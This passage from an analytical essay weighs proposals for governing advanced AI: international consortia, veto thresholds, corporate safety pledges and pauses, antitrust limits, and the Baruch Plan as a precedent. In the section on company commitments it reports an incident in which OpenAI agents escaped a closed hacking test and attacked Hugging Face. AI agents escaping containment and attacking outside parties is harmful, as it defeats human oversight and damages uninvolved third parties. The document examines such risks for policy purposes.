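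Both nuclear agreements broke down slowly enough for governments to respond. Under the Iran deal, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. The deal lengthened that time by removing centrifuges and uranium, which makes it much closer to Davidson's freeze than to Plan A, where the stock of chips grows.

The speed of an intelligence explosion also determines whether advance notice of withdrawal is useful. New START let either side withdraw with three months' notice, which was reasonable for weapons that take years to build. If a party to Plan A could complete an intelligence explosion in two weeks, it would finish long before a three-month notice period ended. The MIRI draft has stricter rules for leaving, but a country that had already completed an intelligence explosion might have little interest in following them.

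## Who would govern a joint arrangement, and who would be left out?

Rivals who own a project together have less reason to attack it, but first they have to agree on who runs it. They need rules for who can join, how members vote, who owns the results and who can use the AI. Researchers have published four main designs.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory, which would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests copying Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), labelled a work in progress, turns this idea into a draft treaty. *Building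 CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mainly European research centre named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies but letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them.

| Design | Members | Votes and ownership | Access to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
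| MAGIC | Any state that signs | No voting rule or ownership shares | Members share the benefits, but few people see the most advanced research |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding countries, and others that buy in | Votes follow shares: 52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight founders together | Members, plus restricted access for outsiders that follow the rules |
| CERN for AI | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | A board of member countries has final control | Researchers and companies work with the centre, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology |
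| Open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Votes follow shares, but some shares carry many more votes than others | Customers, unless the host government restricts sales |

### How the four designs would work

MAGIC's members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere else, the same limit as in the MIRI draft. Scientists would work at a heavily guarded site with no internet connection, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving the existing ones safe. The first products would be tools for particular scientific problems, such as curing cancer, because other countries could use such discoveries at almost no extra cost.

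The laboratory couldn't share everything. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a method for getting more out of small, safe models might also make large, dangerous ones much more powerful. Somebody would have to vet each discovery before even the member states could see it, and the proposal leaves open who would choose the vetters. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, claims that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but that claim is hard to judge without a voting rule.

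Intelsat shows that countries can set up a joint project quickly. The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. The United States negotiated with a small group of allies and reached an agreement within two years. By 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

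The allies accepted American control at first because the United States promised to renegotiate later. It kept the promise, and from 1973 its share of the votes was capped at 40%, however much it used the system. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought accepts that a country whose lead was growing might be less willing to make this trade. Its draft treaty for AI promises permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If an intelligence explosion takes months, the leader could stop needing its partners well before that deadline.

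To guard against this, Forethought would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for them. It would also encrypt the trained models and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking one would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would develop the models under contract.

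The proposed European centre is less ambitious. It is closer to a way for Europe to avoid depending on other people's AI than to a truce, because it wouldn't stop anyone else from building advanced AI. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that it would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, while Anthropic alone has committed to buying $895 billion of compute. Bostrom also doubts that a centre with staff from many countries could keep its secrets or work as fast as a company.

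Bostrom's own proposal is the closest to the present system. A rival government could buy shares in the leading American company, perhaps up to 20% for each country. It would then lose money if it sabotaged the company, and rich American shareholders would have a reason to oppose a seizure by Washington. Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States.

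Worldwide share ownership would be only slightly fairer than an American government project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything, Bostrom puts the government project at 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Votes could be more concentrated than ownership. As an illustration, Bostrom imagines shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a company's founders held 1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but the company would have to choose to spread them.

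Foreign shareholders would also depend on the American government, which would collect most of the tax and could still ban the sale of the best AI abroad, so they might own part of a company whose products they couldn't use.

### How a threshold creates a veto

A council member can block a decision if the other members together have less than the required share of votes. Suppose the United States has 40% of the votes, China has 35%, and all other countries together have 25%.

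| | If decisions need more than half | If decisions need two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The others can outvote it, with 60% | It can block anything |
| China | The others can outvote it, with 65% | It can block anything |
| Other countries | They decide whenever the United States and China disagree | They can neither pass nor block anything that the two agree on |

The higher threshold gives both superpowers a veto without changing anyone's share of the votes. It also takes away most of the other countries' influence. With a simple majority, the superpowers would have to compete for those countries' support, but with a two-thirds majority they need each other's votes instead, and their combined 75% is enough to pass a decision.

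In Forethought's version of Intelsat, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five of the other eight founders to agree, and any four of them could block a major decision. But the other members would never have more than 48% of the votes between them, so they couldn't overrule the United States.

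China could join by buying shares, but even if it bought all 23% on sale, the other members would have 77% and could outvote it. Forethought did not intend the project as an equal partnership with China, which it presumes the United States would refuse. The project would be an alliance that China could join rather than a truce between the two strongest rivals.

The United States' power would also depend on which shares count toward the two-thirds threshold. Companies can buy some of the 23%, but their shares carry no votes. If the threshold applied only to shares that somebody could vote with, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes before any country had bought in. That is 67.5%, just enough to take major decisions alone. Only the requirement for the founders' consent would then restrain it, and the treaty text at the end of Forethought's proposal omits that requirement.

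A veto can also let its holder block action against itself. Forethought counts enforcement of the treaty as a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty for its own violations. A better rule might exclude the accused country from the vote, but the most powerful member would be the least likely to accept it.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when a vote fails. A veto makes the project more cautious if releasing a new model requires two-thirds of the votes, but less cautious if training continues until two-thirds vote to stop it. A council that wanted to be careful would require a large majority to go ahead and a small one to pause.

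Intelsat's founders limited how long Europe could block some decisions. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant some support from Europe. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so their votes could then replace Europe's. In practice, Forethought reports, members made most decisions unanimously. But they didn't fear that a rival's satellite would conquer the world, so their record is weaker evidence of how an AI agreement would work.

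### One ruler or a small club

An agreement among the powerful may replace one possible ruler with a small group of rulers. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposed project have less than a tenth, and would own 67% of the project. Forethought admits that this is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give more than one country a say.

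The draft reserves 10% of the shares for all countries that follow the rules. Half of this would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. India, with more than four times as many people as the United States, would get about 1% of all shares. The United States would hold more than 200 times as much per person as India, though India, unlike the United States, would get its shares for free.

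Outsiders might even lose something when powerful rivals make peace, because rivals competing for allies have reasons to be generous. Intelsat reached poor countries partly because the United States wanted to keep them out of the Soviet camp. After the Cold War, that mattered much less to Washington, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company. If the United States and China agreed to share control of AI, smaller countries would lose the chance to play one against the other.

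Opponents of centralisation also worry that great power would corrupt the people who held it. Most people behave reasonably well partly because they need others to work with them, trade with them or vote for them. A project that needed nobody's help would free its leaders from this pressure, and it would attract people who wanted that freedom for bad reasons. Even if its leaders were kind, everyone else would depend on their goodwill, and their successors might not be kind. A large coalition of countries would be better than one company, but it would still need the consent of ordinary citizens, which would be hard to get during a fast take-off.

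One advantage of a coalition over a single ruler is that each member fears domination by the rest. Forethought argues that each country would therefore demand checks and balances. It also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a group of them is safer than one leader chosen at random. This is a good argument for joint control among the members, but joint control would help outsiders much less, because members who fear each other will write rules to protect themselves.

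### When attack is easier than defence

The best argument for central control is that some weapons may be much easier to use than to stop. If superhuman AI could help a small group design a plague that no vaccine could contain in time, distributing that AI widely would be catastrophic. Deterrence wouldn't solve this, because some people don't care whether they survive. The AI's spread would also be hard to reverse, since the cost of training a given system falls every year.

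Suppose that each independent holder of such an AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a global disaster in any year, whether by accident or on purpose. The yearly risk of a disaster is then about 0.3% with three holders and about 63% with a thousand. On these assumptions, having many holders would be too dangerous, however fair it would be.

This argument depends on whether weapons become easy to build before defences do. If defences come first, for example because AI finds and repairs weaknesses in software before attackers can use them, having more holders would be much less dangerous. The argument also supports tight control over AI that can design plagues, but it doesn't show that the same few people should own the income from AI or decide which medicines to develop with it. A central authority could check AI systems for dangerous abilities and let everyone use the systems that lack them, which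 is roughly what MAGIC's supporters want for AI that does only narrow tasks.

People who favour several independent holders would accept somewhat more risk of misuse in exchange for less risk of tyranny. If one holder threatened to cut off a small country, the country could turn to another. The holders could also expose each other's secret loyalties and offer lower prices to win customers. But the holders have to be independent of one another. Hausenloy and colleagues consider dividing MAGIC into a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each free to choose its own research. This might produce better science, but laboratories that all answered to one authority would do little to restrain it.

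Having only a few holders also makes collusion easy. Three companies or governments could divide the world among themselves almost as easily as they could compete for it. The right number of holders therefore depends on two risks that nobody can yet measure, so a treaty should not fix it permanently. If the reason for having only a few holders is a lack of defences, the treaty should require those holders to admit others as defences improve.

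### What middle powers and the public would get

Under Plan A, the United States and China would make the rules. *Introducing Plan A* describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. It considers this a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", on the grounds that no other country could do much with AI.

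Middle powers, such as Japan, Germany and Canada, have reason to want more than a token role. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, then demand votes, kill switches and part of each encrypted model. They could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They could also start their own project, similar to the centre that Petropoulos and colleagues want to build.

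These demands imply that the middle powers matter more than Plan A suggests. Plan A is right that they are far behind in building AI, but most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the machines that print them come from the Netherlands. A country that can stop the supply of chips has a good deal of influence over AI, at least for now. Some of the threats are less believable, because a country that closed its market to American AI would hurt its own economy, and one that supplied China might lose American protection. Forethought replies that the threats needn't be very credible, because the United States would give up little by accepting the demands and would still control most decisions.

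Non-members would have less to bargain with. Those that followed Forethought's proposed rules could buy restricted access to AI, trade in products made with it and receive part of the profits. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. A country that trained its own frontier models without permission would lose all of this. But the members would decide by vote whether a country had followed the rules, so they could take these benefits away from a country that had no say in the decision.

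The general public could be excluded even if its government had a seat. A dictatorship's vote would not represent the people who live under it, and a democratic government might secretly agree to things its voters would reject. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) calls for the benefits of AI to be shared broadly and for decisions about how AI transforms work and society to have democratic support. It also opposes AI monopolies, which would seem to rule out MAGIC. Its demand that nobody develop superintelligence without strong public support would give ordinary people something close to a veto, if governments honoured it.

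Under open global investment, people could buy shares and vote for themselves. Most people in poor countries couldn't afford enough shares to matter, so Bostrom suggests that charities, religious organisations or state funds buy shares on their behalf and let those people decide how to vote. A fund with a few per cent of the ordinary shares could insist on answers from the company's directors, but it would almost never win a vote against founders who had 1,000 votes a share.

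### What would last once outsiders lost their leverage

Most of these protections would be strongest at first, while the leading countries still needed foreign chips, workers and markets. Forethought notes that the United States could become much less dependent on its allies if it built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. After that, the holders would keep their promises only as long as they wanted to or someone could still force them to.

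| Protection | How holders could end it when they no longer needed outsiders |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to AI | Raise the price, offer a weaker model or cut off the service |
| A share of the income | Stop paying, or move the profits somewhere that the agreement doesn't cover |
| Data centres on outsiders' territory | Build enough compute at home, or take the data centres by force |
| Votes | Ignore the result or leave the organisation |
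| Kill switches and divided models | Secretly copy an unlocked model and run it on chips without the switch |
| Rights that members can't revoke | Break them, if no court or army can respond |

Data centres and kill switches should give outsiders more lasting leverage than votes or promises, because the holders would find them harder to get round. If outsiders held nearly half of the world's compute, the holders couldn't easily do without it, but a single data centre in each country would provide little more than income. Each host would also need to be able to shut its data centres down or run them without a foreign code, since otherwise it would only be providing land.

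Rights that members can't revoke have a similar weakness. A treaty could forbid reducing a country's share of the income without its consent. This would help if the holders disagreed among themselves, because one of them could defend an outsider by citing a rule they had all signed. But the rule wouldn't protect the outsider if the holders agreed to break it.

Outsiders might also survive on the holders' generosity. If AI creates enormous wealth, supporting everyone would cost its owners very little. Bostrom calculates that a person who owned 1,000 galaxies could give ten solar systems to every human alive by donating 0.1% of them. Outsiders are more likely to receive support if the holders can act independently. Suppose there are five holders and each has a 50% chance of being generous. If each can give without asking the others, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If they form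 a council that decides by majority, the chance falls to 50%, the same as with a single ruler. Such support would make people comfortable but wouldn't give them any power to object if it stopped.

Protection built into the AI itself could last longest. Forethought would forbid the project from training AI loyal to any single country or person. Outsiders could ask for more, such as AI that refused to help anyone invade them or take away their share of the income. If the AI kept refusing after the outsiders had lost their leverage, the holders would need other AI to act against them.

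To get an AI with limits that its holders can't remove by retraining, outsiders would have to act while they could still demand access to the training data and the finished model. The AI would also have to refuse to help train a successor without the same limits, or the holders could replace it. Nobody yet knows how to confirm that a superhuman AI would behave this way, and an AI that its holders can't retrain would be very dangerous if its training had gone wrong.

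## Can the companies hold a truce by themselves?

Treaties and joint projects need governments, which can take years to agree. The leading AI companies could act much sooner because there are few enough of them for their chief executives to meet as a group. OpenAI, one of these companies, was discussing what it would give up for a safer outcome long before it had much to lose.

### Early promises of sacrifice

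In September 2017 OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory whose founders were arguing about who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Elon Musk and Sam Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind laboratory, would become the dictator. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should therefore not adopt a structure that would let Musk become one. The emails, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, contained no enforceable promise. The quarrel about trusting one person with AGI ended up adding a competitor, as Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

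In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. By AGI it meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious, whether it had the right values and how likely it was to succeed. At the end of 2026 someone could argue that Anthropic qualifies, since it is level with OpenAI and recruits people on its reputation for safety. OpenAI has not announced that Anthropic qualifies, and the two still compete for customers, staff and chips. Another weakness is that the clause applies when a rival is about to succeed first, but a race is usually most dangerous when the competitors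 are level and each can deny that the other is ahead.

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is much more exact. Before anyone knew who would win, a company would sign a contract to give away part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. In their example, the company gives away none of its annual profit below 0.1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

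The world's annual output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the obligation would begin at a profit of $120 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion would be too little to reach that even if it were all profit. A company that earned $2.4 trillion would give away about $250 billion, or roughly a tenth.

Accountants can measure profit and courts can enforce contracts, so this promise leaves much less to the company's judgement than OpenAI's charter does. A company could still reinvest its income to keep its recorded profit low, and one that had gained power over everybody might ignore the courts. No leading AI company has announced signing such a contract.

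OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to the non-profit. It dropped this promise when it restructured in 2025, citing competition. It said the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

### From a letter to an accord

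On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a short letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted chief executives and chief scientists among the first to sign, and Willison later found 1,324 names, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

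Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The letter is some evidence that the companies instead face Katzke and Futerman's more hopeful trust dilemma, but it is weak evidence because signing required no sacrifice and employees don't decide what their companies do.

The letter came after an alarming failure that month. About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his reasons for slowing down. He thought that an extra year or two, spent on making AI safe, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

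1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

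Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step would help outsiders see whether a company that claimed to be slowing down really was, though it doesn't slow anything down itself.

The other leaders' replies differed more than the headlines suggested. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, counts Hassabis among those who endorsed a variation of the plan within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't endorse it. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers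 won't buy a dangerous product.

Musk's version would reduce misuse by the public, but it would not affect the race to build stronger AI. It would also widen the gap between what a few insiders can use and what everyone else has, which makes it easier to seize power. Zuckerberg's argument works for dangers that fall on customers, but Hugging Face was the victim of a test OpenAI was running on its own models, and it could not have protected itself by buying from another company.

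On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

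The accord does not limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also lacks a common auditor or test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its word.

In a further OpenAI proposal on 30 November, Altman and Brockman asked developers to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

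| Commitment or proposal in 2026 | Who can check it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter: asks for tools to set the pace | Nobody needs to, since it contains no promise | Nothing |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, as far as each company lets them look | Bad publicity |
| White House accord: internal controls and outside audits | Auditors that each company can choose, and its own board | Bad publicity, and perhaps the president's displeasure |
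| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Altman and Brockman name nobody | They name no penalty |

OpenAI suggests judging capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't reproduce them, because OpenAI calculates them on its own private code. If a limit depended on such figures, a company near it would have a reason to make its model look worse than it was.

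The evaluators have made more progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that they had begun work at Anthropic. But Zvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who depends on a company for access can't easily show that the company is hiding something.

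### Pauses without partners

The companies have done more on their own than they have promised each other to do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and suspended work on its next Astra model. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes OpenAI's view that this came at a "real competitive cost".

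Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, although the delay did not follow an incident. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the trained model from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

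Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next company were three months behind, the delay would erase nearly half of Anthropic's lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects and released new models earlier in November.

These pauses show that the companies will give up some time for safety, but each company was also protecting itself. A stolen model would help Anthropic's rivals, and another attack by OpenAI's agents could bring lawsuits or new regulation. So the pauses don't show how much the companies would give up purely for other people's benefit.

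One company's pause also did not oblige another to do anything. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed a way to change this. When a company's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, the company would pause and notify the others, who would pause similar work until they had precautions in place. Under such a rule, the Hugging Face attack might have stopped work at Anthropic and Google as well as at OpenAI. Amodei expressed the same idea without the obligation when he wrote that every company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

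In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. After that, it would pause on these grounds only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards in Anthropic's policy by itself.

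The argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The new condition also excuses Anthropic from pausing whenever the race is close, as it was at the end of 2026. Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway. So its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do, and a rival deciding whether to slow down in return would have had to rely on its own opinion of Amodei.

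Anthropic is also trying out a rule that each model that advances the frontier must wait 14 days before helping to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. If a company finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of this research for about 15% of the time until its successor arrived, while a 90-day wait would keep it out for almost all of that time. Under the longer wait, the company would build each new model with help from its second-newest finished model. That might slow an intelligence explosion considerably, but no company could easily adopt such a wait alone because it would slow its own progress.

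### When a truce looks like a cartel

American law allows a company to slow down by itself, but it may forbid several companies from agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pacing agreement could count as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

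A safety motive may not protect a truce from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and left any exception for safety to Congress.

A truce could be illegal because each side makes its restraint depend on the other's. By 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

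Plaintiffs who win such a case can collect three times their losses. Courts also generally refuse to enforce an illegal agreement. A company could therefore owe heavy damages for keeping a pact and nothing for breaking it, which would give it a reason to break the truce.

Several AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" because he suspects the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes present and former officials who think companies can already cooperate on safety without an exemption. The government's 2014 guidance, for example,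 lets competitors share technical information about cyber threats. But it doesn't settle whether they may agree on when to train or release a model, which is what a slowdown requires.

Competition lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and so helps competition. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies' own statements have made their position hard to defend, because economists will look at whether output falls, not why. He thinks they should have agreed on safety tests and let any delay follow from those.

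The officials' suspicion has some basis. European carmakers once cooperated on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that met regularly to set safety standards could likewise agree that none of them would be safer than the rest. Any exemption should therefore cover only specific limits that a regulator has approved and leave each company free to be more careful. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law haven't made a deal with each other.

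### Newcomers, investors and foreign rivals

Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could legally agree to slow down, other companies would be tempted to overtake them by continuing at full speed. Meta and xAI already have the money and chips to try, and the White House accord they signed doesn't commit them to any particular pace. The members of the agreement would have to either admit each newcomer on terms it liked or stop it. Private companies can't lawfully stop a competitor, and if they could, the critics who call the agreement a cartel would be right.

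Investors may not be as much of an obstacle as they seem. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports, and it has promised to buy compute worth about eleven times that much. A company with such commitments can't stop growing for long. Yet when Anthropic announced its delay, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay, but they evidently didn't regard six weeks as a disaster. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against profit. A year's delay would be a much harder test, especially if OpenAI used it to take Anthropic's customers.

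Foreign companies limit how much time an American pact could gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind, so it would draw level in about six months if American companies stopped work. If they worked at half speed instead, it would need a year, but they would make six months' progress in that year, so the delay would still be six months. In general, the delay they can gain before China draws level equals the lead they started with.

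The extra year or two Amodei wants is at least twice that. The calculation ignores that Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat too, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead with tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. But if those measures fail, American companies can gain the time he wants and keep their lead only if China slows down as well.

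### Promises first or laws first

Amodei argues that companies should act before the law requires it because legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly. He also believes that good practices spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. The evaluators are an example of a practice spreading. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment the same day, and the White House accord included outside auditors less than three weeks later.

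However, the practices that have spread so far require fairly small sacrifices. A company that works with evaluators and publishes reports gives up some secrecy and puts up with some annoyance, while a lasting limit on speed could make it lose the race. Recruits and customers can reward the safest company for a policy they like, but to keep them, it still needs the best models or nearly the best.

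Amodei doesn't think promises are enough. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In June he had already asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November proposals would also let the authorities stop a company from training such a model or using it internally, and would make evaluators and waiting periods compulsory.

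Zvi supports most of this but doubts that the rules would have much effect. Anthropic's risk reports are useful because it writes them in good faith, and he thinks another company could meet the same requirement with a report that revealed very little. Other critics want much stricter rules. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected to Amodei's June proposals because he thinks governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its release.

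The US government can act when it wants to. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models entirely for several weeks this year to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. No voluntary agreement has ever forced a company to withdraw a model. But these orders controlled who could use existing models, and the companies could keep training their successors.

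So it makes sense for the companies to start with whatever they can do by themselves. Evaluators can learn what they need to see before a law sets out their powers, and a 14-day wait may show whether a longer one would work. But the companies need a government that can punish violations if a limit on speed is to hold even when a company would benefit from breaking it. An American law could punish American companies, though it would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

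## Why have the leading states not made such an agreement?

Only governments could bind Anthropic and DeepSeek to the same limits. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time, but neither government has agreed to slow its own AI development. States came closer to this kind of agreement in 1946, when the United States proposed putting the atomic bomb under international control. The Soviet Union refused, and some of its reasons would apply to China today.

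### The Baruch Plan

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and start negotiating before an arms race began. That September, two American science policymakers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such ideas became official policy. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a hard line with the Soviets, but softened it when he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. In December 1945 he adopted a version of Bush's plan, under which the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. That same month, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

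The most detailed proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer prepared for the State Department. They believed that inspections alone would not be enough. Instead, a UN Atomic Development Authority would own every uranium mine and refinery in the world and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. (People believed at the time that this was possible, but it isn't.)

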